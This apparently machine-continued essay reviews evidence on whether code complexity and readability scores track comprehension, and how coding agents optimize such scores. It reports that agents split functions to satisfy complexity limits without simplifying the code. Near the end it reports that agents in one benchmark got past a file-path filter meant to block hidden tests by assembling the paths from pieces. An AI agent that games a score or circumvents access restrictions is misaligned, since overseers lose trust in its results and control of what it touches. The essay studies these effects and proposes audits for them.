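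Experiments have not settled how code length affects comprehension, partly because researchers tend to choose snippets within a narrow range of lengths. Chin and Holmes think this helps explain why comprehension studies contradict one another. Some found that longer code was harder to understand, others found no effect, and one found that length helped. *The Role of Method Chains* (2016) found no significant relationship between size and reading time, comprehension or readability ratings. Chin and Holmes did not test readers. They assume that developers understood code that passed review and stayed in use. Their data can therefore show that length rises with the other metrics, but not that it slows readers down.

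### Splitting a function with 17 decisions

Function splitting is the edit that complexity limits most obviously encourage. For example, a function `process_order` with 17 decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 18. If a team's limit is 6, each function can hold at most five decisions, so the developer needs at least four functions. They could have 5, 4, 4 and 4 decisions, giving complexities of 6, 5, 5 and 5.

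| | One function | Four functions | Seventeen functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Highest complexity | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Average complexity | 18 | 5.25 | 2 |
| Total complexity | 18 | 21 | 34 |

All 17 decisions are still there, but total complexity rises because it is the number of decisions plus the number of functions. A team will record a large improvement if it tracks the highest or average value, but a worse result if it tracks the total.

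Whether a reader gains depends on things that none of these numbers measure. Here are two ways to make the split, with the remaining five decisions left out:

```python
def process_order(order, customer):
    check_order(order)
    price = discounted_price(order, customer)
    shipping = shipping_price(order)
    # ... 5 decisions about payment

def process_order(order, customer):
    state = {"order": order, "customer": customer}
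    prepare(state)
    process_items(state)
    finalize(state)
    # ... 5 decisions about payment
```

In the first version, each helper takes what it needs and returns a result. Someone fixing a shipping bug can read the main function and `shipping_price`, which hold 9 of the 17 decisions, and trust the other helpers to do what their names say. In the second version, every helper can read and change `state`. To find out why the shipping price is wrong, the reader may have to know what `prepare` stored there and whether `process_items` overwrote it, which means jumping between four functions and reading all 17 decisions.

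Splitting a function into independent parts reduces the number of paths a reader has to consider. If the 17 decisions are separate if-statements in a row, the original function has up to 2¹⁷ = 131,072 paths. Four independent parts have up to 2⁵ + 2⁴ + 2⁴ + 2⁴ = 80 in total, because a reader can consider each part separately. If the parts share state, what happens in one can depend on the path taken through another, so the reader may still face the original number of combinations.

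Some splits also add decisions. If the original function could stop early, a `return` moved into a helper ends only the helper. The main function then needs its own test of whether to continue, which gives it six decisions and a complexity of 7. That puts it over the limit again, and another split may follow.

*Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, a newsletter essay, describes how cyclomatic complexity and function size, which are proxies for how legible a single function is, diverge from the legibility of a whole module when too many functions obscure the flow of code and data. The 17-function version in the table has the best score and would probably be the worst to read.

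### Experiments that changed the code

da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, tested function extraction on 32 undergraduates with about a year of Java experience. Each student read eight programs of 6 to 18 lines and said what they would print. Four programs had all their code in the main method, and the other four had one piece of logic in a separate method with a descriptive name. Nobody saw both versions of the same program, and an eye tracker recorded where the students looked. The table gives the median time that they spent on the lines that differed.

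| Program | All in one method | Extracted method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial | 62.2 s | 13.1 s | −79% |
| Highest grade in a list | 77.7 s | 23.7 s | −70% |
| Sum of the numbers up to n | 8.8 s | 21.6 s | +146% |
| Check whether numbers are even | 4.7 s | 9.8 s | +108% |
| Area of a square | 2.5 s | 6.9 s | +167% |
| All eight programs | 127.5 s | 111.2 s | −13%, not significant |

The other three programs showed no significant difference. Extraction helped with two of the programs that had a loop and hurt when the extracted method contained a single short expression. In the simple cases, students looked back and forth between the call and the method even though the name described what it did. Reading time fell by three quarters in one program and more than doubled in another, but the usual score, the highest cyclomatic complexity, was the same in both versions of every program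 because the extracted logic keeps its own decisions.

The method names may account for part of the gain. In the factorial program, the word "factorial" appears only in the extracted version, so students who read the other version had to infer the code's purpose from the loop. The one-method version of the area program already had a variable called `area`, so the new method name added nothing. The results for single programs are also fairly uncertain, because only 16 students read each version and reliably detecting even a large difference (0.8 standard deviations) takes about 26 per version.

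To isolate the effect of structure, an experiment has to give both groups the same information. *On the comprehensibility of functional decomposition* did this while comparing a single function with several functions for each of two tasks. According to Chin and Holmes, the helper functions had good names, and the single function had comments describing the same blocks of code. The expected advantage of decomposition did not appear, and they suspect this is because the comments served the same purpose as the names. If so, the benefit that people attribute to small functions comes largely from labelling the parts, which a developer can do without changing the complexity score.

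Readers may also do better on one task and worse on another. In *An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification and Understanding*, Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge (2023) asked 40 students to modify one of two designs. Students with the more modular design completed the change more successfully, but they tended to understand the code less well. This is plausible because good modularity lets people change one part without learning how the rest works. A team that tests only modification or only understanding could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

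The kind of split matters too. Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981), in *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, gave each of 48 experienced programmers one of eight versions of a program and a 20-question quiz. The program was either undivided or divided in one of three ways, and each form appeared with and without comments. Programmers did significantly better with abstract data types, which keep data together with the operations on it, than with any other form. That fits the argument about shared state, although only six people read each version. Comments also improved quiz scores.

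Later experiments on comments have had conflicting results. Wilson (2021), in *Commenting source code*, describes a 2018 experiment with 277 programmers that tested whether comments affected the speed and correctness of small tasks. Chin and Holmes report that comments made no difference to comprehension, although the participants believed that they helped. The commented version had deliberately obscure names so that both versions would carry a similar amount of information, which is a sensible control, but hardly anyone writes code that way. Another study found that comments improved readability ratings but not comprehension, and its replication found that they improved comprehension but not ratings. In *Investigating the Readability of Test Code* (2024), several kinds of modification to test code made no significant difference to readability ratings overall, but readers preferred the versions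 with comments.

The evidence on names and notation is somewhat clearer, though here too some studies have found no effect. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which professional C# developers searched for a defect in code whose variable names were full words, abbreviations or single letters. They found the defect fastest when the names were full words. A blog post, *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2014), summarises an experiment in which programmers predicted the output of several versions of the same program. The versions had the same cyclomatic complexity and line count and differed only in formatting, variable names and use of types, but these differences could strongly affect how well people did.

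Reducing nesting allows a cleaner test than splitting functions, because a developer can often flatten code without moving any of it to another function. *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers* (Saha, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that checks whether a number is prime. Removing two unnecessary `else` branches lowers its Cognitive Complexity from 8 to 4, while its cyclomatic complexity stays at 4. If readers understand the new version faster, this supports Cognitive Complexity's penalties over a plain count of decisions.

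Saha and colleagues' own experiment with readers was much less specific. They prompted a language model to keep each function within seven points on a complexity scale similar to Cognitive Complexity, and the model could extract methods, reduce nesting, remove duplication, improve names and reorder statements. Twenty first-semester students, in two groups of ten, each studied a basic, an intermediate and an advanced Python program, all short, for up to 15 minutes per program. The first group read the original code and could use web search and ChatGPT. The second group read the original, had the tool rewrite it, and then studied both versions. All the students rated their own understanding from 1 to 5.

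| Rating | Original code only | Original and rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying key functions and their roles | 2.97 | 3.90 |
| Clarity of the code's structure | 3.17 | 3.87 |
| Understanding the purpose | 3.23 | 3.80 |
| Following the logic | 2.93 | 3.50 |

The ratings rose by 0.57 to 0.93 points, but a lower complexity score is only one possible reason. The second group consisted of different students and had two versions to compare, and several of its members praised the explanations and examples that came with the new code. None of the four ratings required students to show that they understood.

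Another reason to doubt that the score drove the improvement is that the prompt often left it unchanged. When Saha and colleagues ran the prompt on the full set of 974 programs that the students' tasks came from, Cognitive Complexity stayed the same in about three quarters of them with either of the two models they tried. The students used a different model and a deliberately mixed set of tasks, so the share may have been lower for them. But if many of their programs also kept the same score, the better ratings must have come mainly from names, explanations or a second look at the same problem. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that novices like this kind of help, but weak evidence about complexity scores.

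Some changes that developers regard as improvements don't affect scores either. Chin and Holmes describe a study by Fakhoury and colleagues, who collected code changes in which developers said they were improving readability. Four published readability models failed to reflect the improvement.

### Running the test on a team's own code

To run its own version of these experiments, a team needs functions from its codebase, the kind of edit its developers or tools make to satisfy the score, and readers who have seen neither version.

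The edit must not change what the code does, or the two groups will be reading programs that do different things. At a minimum, the edited code must pass the existing tests. When Saha and colleagues asked a language model to make the 974 programs more readable without their special constraints, 36 of the rewritten programs failed their tests, half of them because the logic had changed. In one of their examples, a function called `avg(a, b)` returns a + b, and a model "corrects" it by dividing the sum by two.

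Other features that affect reading should stay the same as well. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) recommends controlling every aspect of readability that is not under study, for instance by using an editor's default indentation and highlighting. This is difficult with function splitting because new functions need names, and the names are part of what readers see. The solution is to test more than two versions. Suppose that a team does this with `process_order` and gets the following reading times:

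| Version | Highest complexity | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| One function | 18 | 120 s |
| One function, with a comment above each part | 18 | 102 s |
| Four functions with neutral names (`part_1`, `part_2`) | 6 | 124 s |
| Four functions with descriptive names | 6 | 100 s |

The middle two rows show that the split alone saves no time. Nearly all of the 20-second difference between the first and last rows comes from the descriptions, so comparing only those two would wrongly credit the lower complexity. The team could keep the single function, with its complexity of 18, add three comments and get almost the same result.

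Each reader should see only one version of each function, with some functions in their original form and others edited. Da Costa and colleagues arranged their experiment this way, so that a fast reader contributed to both sides of the comparison.

The questions have to depend on the property that the edit changes. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* gives the example of indentation, which helps people see the block structure of code. If the task doesn't depend on that structure, the experiment will show no effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that indentation never matters. For a split function, at least one question should concern a single part, and another should require the reader to follow a value through several parts. A small modification task is also useful, because Tempero and colleagues found different results for changing code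 and understanding it.

The result is easiest to use as a share of the predicted improvement:

share = measured change in time / (change in score × slope in unedited code)

At the earlier slope of 2.25 seconds per point of Cognitive Complexity, an edit that lowers the score from 20 to 12 should save readers 8 × 2.25 = 18 seconds. If they actually save 5 seconds, the edit achieves 5/18, or 28%, of the predicted saving. A share near 100% would mean that lowering the score works about as well as the correlation suggests, and a share near zero would point to a purely causal Goodhart effect. A negative share means the edit made the code slower to read.

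Small experiments can miss an effect. If individual reading times have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, detecting an 18-second reduction with 80% probability takes about 44 independent readings per version. Detecting a 5-second reduction takes about 565. A team that tests ten colleagues and finds no difference has learned very little. Fewer people are needed if everyone reads both original and edited functions. It makes sense to test the most common kind of edit first and to pool the results from many functions.

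Checking only whether the score responds to changes takes much less work. Wang and Barr applied 13 kinds of transformation that should make code less readable, and their model's score moved in the expected direction in 93.8% of cases in Java and 87.6% in Python. The older models they tested did worse. This is a useful check on the score, but the researchers decided in advance which versions were less readable, and nobody timed readers on the transformed code. The check also covers only changes that make code worse, whereas a team that optimizes a score needs to know what happens to readers when the score improves.

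A score with a low share may still help find functions that deserve a closer look, as long as nobody has edited them to improve the score. A merge gate that rejects functions above a limit is harder to defend, because it makes developers produce the kind of edits that failed the test. The share also applies only to the kind of edit tested. Flattening nested code might deliver most of the predicted saving and splitting functions almost none, even when both lower Cognitive Complexity by the same number of points.

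## Checking what a coding agent changed to improve its score

A coding agent that receives a score after every edit can change hundreds of functions in one run, far more than a team can test on readers. But the team can compare the code from before and after the run to work out which kinds of edit raised the score. If most of the gain came from function splitting, for example, the team only needs to test a sample of the splits on readers.

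### A complexity report after every edit

In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave coding agents a complexity report while they worked. Whenever an agent changed code, a tool measured the functions involved and added a message to the agent's context before its next turn. The message listed every changed function with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, most complex first, with an instruction to reduce each one to 6 or lower. For example, an agent that had just written `process_order` with a complexity of 18 would see it at the top of the list.

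The message also contained general advice. It told the agent to flatten nested code with early returns, to move coherent pieces of logic into clearly named helper functions, and to test the result. It warned against arbitrary one-line wrappers and meaningless helpers. An agent could follow this advice without looking at the numbers, so the researchers ran five versions of the experiment:

| Version | Message after a turn that changed code |
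|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Reminder | General advice only |
| Complexity report | Advice and the list of functions above 6 |
| Coverage report | Advice and a list of changed functions with lines that the agent's own tests never run |
| Combined report | Advice and both lists |

As a control, the reminder group gets messages as often as the other groups, with the same advice but no measurements. The difference in results between the reminder and the complexity report therefore comes from the combination of the measurements, the stated limit and a short explanation of the metric in the task description. No group received the limit without the measurements, so we don't know whether the limit of 6 alone would have been enough.

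The four models were GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which have open weights, and GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are proprietary. Each worked on three sets of Python tasks. In Commit0, agents rebuilt 25 libraries from their specifications. In SlopCodeBench, they wrote programs for 35 problems and extended each over three to eight stages, starting every stage with a fresh context. In SWE-EVO, they updated existing projects to their next release. Hidden tests measured whether the final code worked.

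### The erosion index

The main structural measure was the erosion index, the share of a codebase's complexity that sits in functions above a complexity limit. Here the limit was 10:

erosion = (sum of c × √n over functions with c > 10) / (sum of c × √n over all functions)

In this formula, c is a function's cyclomatic complexity and n is its number of lines, not counting blank lines and comments. If `process_order` has a complexity of 18 and 64 lines, it contributes 18 × √64 = 144. If the rest of the program consists of twelve functions with a complexity of 4 and nine lines each, they contribute 12 × 4 × √9 = 144 in total. Only `process_order` has a complexity above 10, so the index is 144/288 = 0.5.

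The four-way split of `process_order` from the earlier example brings the index to zero without removing any decisions. Even a split into two functions with complexities of 10 and 9 would be enough. An agent that keeps every function at 6 or lower always gets an index of zero, so a large fall in erosion mainly confirms that the agent obeyed the report. With the complexity report, 46% to 94% of the listed functions on Commit0 were within the limit by the end, depending on the model, and 94% to 97% on SlopCodeBench. In the reminder group, only 1% to 18% of the over-limit functions that the agents edited ended up within it.

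The table shows the index with the reminder alone and the further change when agents also received the complexity report.

| Model | Commit0, reminder | Commit0, change with report | SlopCodeBench, reminder | SlopCodeBench, change with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.251 | −0.123 | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.231 | −0.120 | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.122 | −0.070 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
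| GPT-6 Luna | 0.311 | −0.266 | 0.696 | −0.692 |
| Pooled | | −0.112 | | −0.246 |

The models differ so much on SlopCodeBench that the individual rows are more informative than the pooled figure. A simple average of the four changes is −0.42, but the researchers gave more weight to more precise estimates, and Haiku's small change was by far the most precise. On SWE-EVO, where most of the code already existed, the report lowered the index by only about 0.004, from a starting value of 0.33.

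Haiku's results also show why the reminder group matters. On SlopCodeBench, the advice-only reminder lowered Haiku's index by 0.383, and the complexity report lowered it by another 0.045. If the experiment had compared only the full report with no message, the whole fall of about 0.43 would have seemed to come from the measurements, but the reminder alone produced nine tenths of it. For Luna, the reminder lowered the index by 0.133 and the report by a further 0.692, so most of the fall came from the measurements.

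### Whether the code still worked

For the complexity report alone, the pooled change in the share of hidden tests passed was +1.0 percentage points on Commit0 and +0.3 on SlopCodeBench, both compatible with no effect. No individual model showed a detectable change on any benchmark, but the intervals were wide, and for some models the data were also compatible with a loss of six points or more.

The combined report may have slightly reduced performance on SlopCodeBench. The pooled change was −1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1. A second analysis modelled the test counts of all four models together and gave an odds ratio of 0.82, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.96. At that ratio, agents that normally pass 75% of a task's tests would pass about 71%. When Chapados and colleagues counted runs with no usable result as zero, the estimate became −4.0 points and its interval no longer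 included zero.

The researchers had hoped that simpler code would also be more correct. They suggest that the benchmarks are too small to show this, because complexity should matter more as a codebase grows, and that many failures come from misread specifications, which simpler code cannot fix. Nobody has tested either explanation yet. The experiment included no human readers, so it does not show whether people find the resulting code easier to understand.

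### Putting the helper functions back

To find out how much of the fall in erosion came from splitting, Chapados and colleagues took the final code from each pair of runs and inlined every eligible helper function that is called from only one place. That is, they treated each helper's code as if it were still written inside the function that calls it. They then recomputed the erosion index.

Since cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions plus one, moving a helper back into its caller adds up the decisions but removes one of the two extra points:

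combined complexity = complexity of caller + complexity of helper − 1

For the four parts of `process_order`, this gives 6 + 5 + 5 + 5 − 3 = 18, the original value. The split's entire gain disappears. The result is different for an edit that removes decisions. Here is `shipping_cost` with its three conditions replaced by a table:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight):
    for limit, price in [(20, 30), (10, 20), (5, 10)]:
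        if weight > limit:
            return price
    return 5
```

The function's cyclomatic complexity falls from 4 to 3, and the gain remains because there is no helper to put back into its caller. The gain also remains if the agent moves two copies of the same logic into one shared helper, because that helper has two callers and one copy of its decisions has been removed.

In the next table, the share left is the fraction of the fall in erosion that remained after inlining. The last column shows the change in the program's total number of branches, which splitting does not reduce. All figures compare the complexity report with the reminder.

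| Benchmark and model | Change in erosion | After inlining | Share left | Change in total branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, DeepSeek | −0.134 | −0.023 | 17% | +1% |
| Commit0, GLM | −0.124 | −0.029 | 23% | 0% |
| Commit0, Haiku | −0.065 | −0.011 | 17% | +4% |
| Commit0, Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | 28% | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, DeepSeek | −0.424 | −0.044 | 10% | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench, GLM | −0.527 | −0.076 | 14% | −16% |
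| SlopCodeBench, Haiku | −0.043 | −0.029 | 67% | −4% |
| SlopCodeBench, Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | 9% | −14% |

With the combined report included, the remaining share ranges from 3% to 46% on Commit0. On SlopCodeBench, it ranges from 8% to 18% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna. Haiku's share there is much higher, but its code had almost no erosion left to remove after the reminder.

On Commit0, DeepSeek and GLM reorganized the same decisions into more functions. Luna also removed about a sixth of its branches. On SlopCodeBench, three models removed 14% to 16% of their branches, so part of the improvement was a real reduction in control flow, though most of the fall in the erosion index came from other changes. Branch totals can also mislead, because a program that does less has fewer branches. On Commit0, some agents built more of the library than others, which raised the total in a few pairs.

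The researchers caution that the inlining audit does not isolate the effect of splitting, because they inlined helpers in both groups, including those written by the library's original developers. If agents in the reminder group had also split many functions, inlining would raise their erosion too, and the difference between the groups would change for reasons unrelated to the report. The share of a gain left after inlining is therefore a rough guide to how much of it depends on helpers with a single caller.

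The audit also doesn't distinguish good splits from bad ones. It removes a helper called `order_fees`, which takes an order and returns its fees, just as it removes `helper2`. Chapados and colleagues judged that 17 of the 20 largest reductions from DeepSeek and GLM divided the code into named, testable concepts. They call this review illustrative, and it covers only the largest reductions, but it suggests that many of the splits were sensible, as the message had instructed. However, well-named extractions slowed down the students in da Costa and colleagues' study on some programs, so splits that look sensible still need to be tested with readers.

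### When the same score guides the agent and judges the result

When coding agents refactor code without a score to improve, they often make changes that barely affect scores. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined coding agents' refactoring in open-source Java projects and found that the two most common changes were renaming variables and changing their types. Class size and complexity improved slightly, but the number of known design problems did not fall consistently.

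*From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) tested what happens when a coding agent can consult a score. The score was CodeHealth, sold by the company CodeScene, which rates code from 1 to 10 based on code smells (patterns such as overlong functions or deep nesting that suggest a design problem). An agent refactored each of 24,620 competitive programming solutions twice. In the unguided run, it used its own judgement to find problems. In the guided run, it could call CodeScene's tool, which listed the smells and gave the score, and it was told to keep refactoring and rechecking until no smells remained. The agent could not see the tests.

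The researchers called a refactoring effective if the new code compiled, passed all its tests and had a higher CodeHealth score than before.

| | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 9,825 | 9,795 | 5,000 |
| Passed the tests, unguided and guided | 62.1%, 59.8% | 77.2%, 68.6% | 82.4%, 78.7% |
| Raised CodeHealth, unguided and guided | 30.6%, 69.6% | 46.9%, 81.8% | 43.0%, 77.2% |
| Effective refactorings, unguided and guided | 17.6%, 42.8% | 33.6%, 54.8% | 34.4%, 60.3% |
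| Starting CodeHealth at which guidance breaks even | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Tokens per guided run, relative to unguided | 5.3 times | 5.4 times | 3.0 times |

The share of effective refactorings rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, but the agent was told to raise CodeHealth, and a refactoring had to raise CodeHealth to count as effective. The gain therefore shows that the agent can raise the score. Hagatulah and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as improvements under the CodeHealth metric. They also note that earlier studies linked CodeHealth to fewer defects and faster development. One of the three authors, Markus Borg, works for CodeScene, as the paper discloses, so an independent replication would be useful, particularly one with another measure of success.

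Guided runs passed fewer of the tests, which are independent of CodeHealth. Part of this loss was unrelated to refactoring. In C++, 618 guided runs produced no new file, mostly because the scoring tool's server failed, and these runs more than account for the 2.3-point drop. In Java, only 93 runs failed this way, and the share of refactorings that compiled and ran but gave wrong answers rose from 12.6% to 19.1%. Guidance therefore seems to have made the agent break more Java programs.

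The agent's changes show how it raised the score. A tool that detects refactoring operations without using CodeHealth found that method extraction rose from 6% to 45% of operations in Java and from 5% to 24% in Python. Variable renaming fell from 41% to 16% of operations in Java, and because the total number of operations also fell, the number of variable renames dropped from about 71,000 to about 12,000. None of the smells in the experiment concerns names, so the agent had little to gain from renaming. It is unknown whether the lost renames would have helped anyone.

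Extraction also created long parameter lists, because the agent usually added a parameter for each variable that the extracted code needed. In Java, the number of methods that CodeHealth flags for having too many arguments rose by about 347% in the guided runs, from 1,080 to 4,825, and by about 161% in the unguided runs. The extra parameters increase coupling, so a change to one method is more likely to require changes to others. CodeHealth counts such smells, but the score still improved because the gains from shorter and less nested methods outweighed them.

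Guidance helped only when a file's starting score was above the break-even point in the table. Below it, the guided agent produced fewer effective refactorings than the unguided one, mainly because it broke more tests. For example, guided refactoring suits a Java file that starts at 8 but not one that starts at 4. The break-even points are rough estimates because only ten of the 5,000 Python files started below 6, and server failures in C++ were more common among files with low scores, which probably makes guidance look worse for those files than it is.

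Guided runs took about twice as many turns as unguided runs and used three to five times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Guided runs succeeded more often, so the difference per effective refactoring was smaller, at 1.7 times as many tokens in Python, 2.0 times in C++ and 3.2 times in Java.

This experiment had no equivalent of the reminder group. The guided agent had a different instruction from the unguided agent, plus an extra tool and outside feedback on each attempt, so the improvement could come from the content of the smell reports or partly from having any outside check.

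A fair comparison also needs an equal budget, since an agent that uses five times the tokens has more chances to improve the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques for improving generated code, giving each the same number of model calls. The simplest technique generated several versions and kept the one that ranked best on a static analyzer (a program that inspects code without running it). A loop that sent the analyzer's warnings back to the model beat this method only on the number of warnings from that analyzer. A language model used as a judge rated the loop's code lower than the simpler method's for every model tested.

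The judge is imperfect, since language models' ratings of code can match people's ratings poorly. Kadam also found that asking a model once for high-quality code increased the number of analyzer warnings, whereas the reminder in the experiment by Chapados and colleagues usually lowered erosion. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things, but they do mean that a team has to measure a reminder's effect instead of assuming it will help.

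### A score that made decompiled code harder to read

A decompiler reconstructs source code from a compiled program. The result is usually hard to read because compilation discards most names and rearranges the control flow. Archibald and Thijssen (2026), in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, wanted an agent to clean up such code. To check that the agent's version still did the same thing, they compiled it and compared its structure with that of the original program. The agent's task was to increase the structural similarity between the two.

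Similarity rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95 within a few rounds, but the code became harder to read. In one function that summed an array, the agent renamed the variable holding the total from `result` to `rax`, the name of a processor register. Names have no effect on the compiled structure, so better names could not raise the score. Types and control flow that stay close to the machine code do help produce a close match, so the easiest way for the agent to score well was to leave the decompiler's awkward output mostly alone.

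The researchers based this on their own reading of the code and did not count how often it happened or ask other people. Similarity was also never meant to measure readability, so the example is a warning about giving an agent one goal and hoping it will respect another.

Archibald and Thijssen then built a composite score with three readability parts:

score = gate × (0.34 × familiarity + 0.33 × simplicity + 0.33 × style)

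Familiarity is based on the surprisal of the code under a small language model. Simplicity combines cyclomatic complexity, nesting depth and length. Style falls as a linter reports more violations per line. The gate is 1 if the recompiled program is at least 85% similar to the original and 0.1 otherwise. In the researchers' example, a function with 0.82 for familiarity, 0.68 for simplicity and 0.71 for style passes the gate and scores 0.74.

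They expected the simplicity part to be difficult to game, because lowering complexity requires actual refactoring. The inlining results make that doubtful. For one function, the formula is

simplicity = 1 − (0.5 × complexity/20 + 0.3 × nesting/8 + 0.2 × length/200)

`process_order` has a complexity of 18, four levels of nesting and 64 lines, and it scores 0.34. A part of it with a complexity of 6, two levels of nesting and 16 lines scores 0.76, even if a reader can't understand it without the other parts.

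In a test on 210 simple C programs, the agent raised the score by 0.420 on average, and 53 programs (25%) did not reach the target of 0.75. When the agent could also run commands, including a compiler, the average gain was 0.509. Most of the gain may have little to do with readability. The decompiler's output did not compile, so every program started with a gate of 0.1. If the three readability parts average 0.6 and never change, passing the gate still raises the score from 0.06 to 0.60, a gain of 0.54. Archibald and Thijssen report that similarity and style contributed most to the improvement, while familiarity and simplicity changed much less.

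The paper also acknowledges that the composite both guided the agent and measured its success, and that nobody has checked it against human readers. It recommends treating the composite as a structured proxy until someone does. Some of the paper's other counts are inconsistent, so its detailed comparison of the two tests is unreliable too.

### When scores disagree

Using several scores makes disagreement between them more likely after an agent changes the code. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) gave a small version of GPT-4o 100 Python classes and a list of standard refactorings to apply. The model never saw a score, and it did not work in an agent-like feedback loop as in the other experiments. The refactored code usually had about the same size and complexity as the original and fewer style warnings, and its Cognitive Complexity was sometimes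 slightly lower. But its average score from a learned readability model (Scalabrino et al., 2018) fell from 0.62 to 0.60, and the score dropped in 70.7% of the tasks.

Midolo and colleagues describe the drop in the average as not statistically significant, but they tested only whether readability had improved. Their 95% interval for the average change runs from −0.038 to −0.010, so a small decline in the model's score is fairly well established.

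The clearest example is a class for arithmetic with complex numbers. The original calculated each result in named steps, and GPT-4o moved the shared work into a general helper that received the arithmetic as a function. In simplified form, the change looks like this:

```python
def add(a, b):
    re = a.real + b.real
    im = a.imag + b.imag
    return complex(re, im)

def add(a, b):
    return combine(a, b, lambda p, q, s, t: (p + q, s + t))
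```

Both versions of `add` have a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and the second is shorter. But a reader of the second has to find `combine`, learn the order in which it passes four numbers, and work out what each letter stands for. The readability model scored the original class 0.56 and the refactored one 0.24. The model seems to be right here, but it may be wrong in other cases, since the 121 metrics that failed to capture understanding in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment included several readability models. When scores disagree about a function, somebody should read it, but the disagreement doesn't show which score is correct.

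An agent can also improve one score while worsening another, even when both are useful. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, the coverage report alone raised the erosion index on SlopCodeBench by 0.057. A team that gave its agents only coverage feedback might see better tests without noticing that the code had become more complex.

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, report a similar conflict among scores such as cyclomatic complexity and the Maintainability Index. In their experiments, the scores contradicted one another and did not reflect how much work it took to change the code. They propose measuring that work directly. Their benchmark takes a finished program, changes its requirements and records how much of the code has to change and whether the new version passes its tests. The four kinds of change are a new feature, a different interface, a different data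 structure and better error handling. For N such changes, the estimated maintenance effort is the average

effort = (effort for change 1 + ... + effort for change N) / N

Wang and colleagues also designed a system for generating maintainable code, which improved these measures by more than 60%. They chose the measures too, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation. Change requests are still useful for an audit because they test the code in a way that a complexity limit does not. If a language model makes the changes, the result shows how easily that model can adapt the code, but a person might find it easier or harder.

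### Auditing a team's own agent

A team can apply the same checks to an agent that it plans to show a readability score. The agent should do each of a set of typical tasks several times with no message, several times with a reminder, and several times with the reminder and the score. The figures below are invented averages for ten tasks.

| Measure | No message | Reminder | Reminder and complexity report |
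|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion index | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Erosion index after inlining | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Total branches | 900 | 860 | 850 |
| Functions with more than four parameters | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Hidden tests passed | 81% | 82% | 80% |

The index falls by 0.35 from the first column to the last, of which the reminder accounts for 0.15 and the report for 0.20. Only 0.04 of the report's gain remains after inlining, so about 80% of it depends on helpers with a single caller. Total branches fall by only about 1%, which also suggests that the report mostly led the agent to move decisions around. The number of functions with long parameter lists more than doubles.

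The team can combine these numbers with an experiment on readers. Suppose it timed readers on both kinds of edit and found that splits delivered 10% of the time savings that the score predicted, while edits that removed decisions delivered 80%. The changes in the report would then deliver roughly 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24% of the predicted savings. This estimate is rough because the inlining share is only approximate, but it is much better than taking the whole fall in erosion at face value. If nobody has timed readers yet, the audit shows that splits are the edits to test first.

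Branch totals need a manual check, because an agent can remove a branch without simplifying the logic. The version of `late_fees` that multiplies each fee by a true-or-false comparison has one branch fewer than the original, even after inlining. A team can list the functions whose branch count fell and read a random sample of them, looking for conditions that have moved into arithmetic, tables or unusual expressions. The team should also confirm that the program still does everything it did before.

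At least one measure should be unknown to the agent and independent of the score in its feedback. A second complexity count would be a weak choice, since it would probably improve along with the first. Hidden tests, the number of long parameter lists and the effort needed for the next change request are better. The agent must also be unable to reach these measures. On Commit0, Chapados and colleagues tried to block access to hidden tests and finished code with a file-path filter, but agents routinely got around it by assembling the paths from pieces, and 36 runs had to be excluded. On the other two benchmarks, the researchers isolated the agents at the operating-system level, and none of the attempts they detected succeeded.

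The comparison should be task by task, because tasks differ far more than versions of the message do. Tasks from the same project also tend to behave alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks. In SWE-EVO, 21 of the 35 tasks came from a single project. Seven of eight estimates for individual models showed a clear fall in erosion when the researchers treated every task as independent, compared with four when they accounted for shared projects.

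For the disagreement check, the team can rank functions by how much more one score improved than another. A function whose Cognitive Complexity fell by ten points while its surprisal went up belongs near the top. One or two developers can then read both versions of the first twenty functions, without knowing which came from the agent, and note which they would rather maintain. If they often prefer the old version, the team has found edits that improved the score without improving the code, and it can look for the same pattern in the rest of the agent's changes.

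## Finding the range in which a score is valid

A readability score can predict comprehension well in ordinary code and fail on code that an agent has been optimizing for weeks. Suppose researchers tested a score on functions of 10 to 50 lines, and the agent now writes functions of two lines. The tool still scores them, but no one has checked those scores against human readers. The extremal Goodhart effect can begin once code leaves the tested range. To test for it, a team first needs to know that range and how much of its optimized code lies outside it.

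### Model insufficiency and change in regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal effect into two subtypes. In model insufficiency, the relation between score and comprehension is the same for all code, but the score is a simplified version of that relation, fitted to limited data. The terms it omits are too small to notice within the data but grow large outside it.

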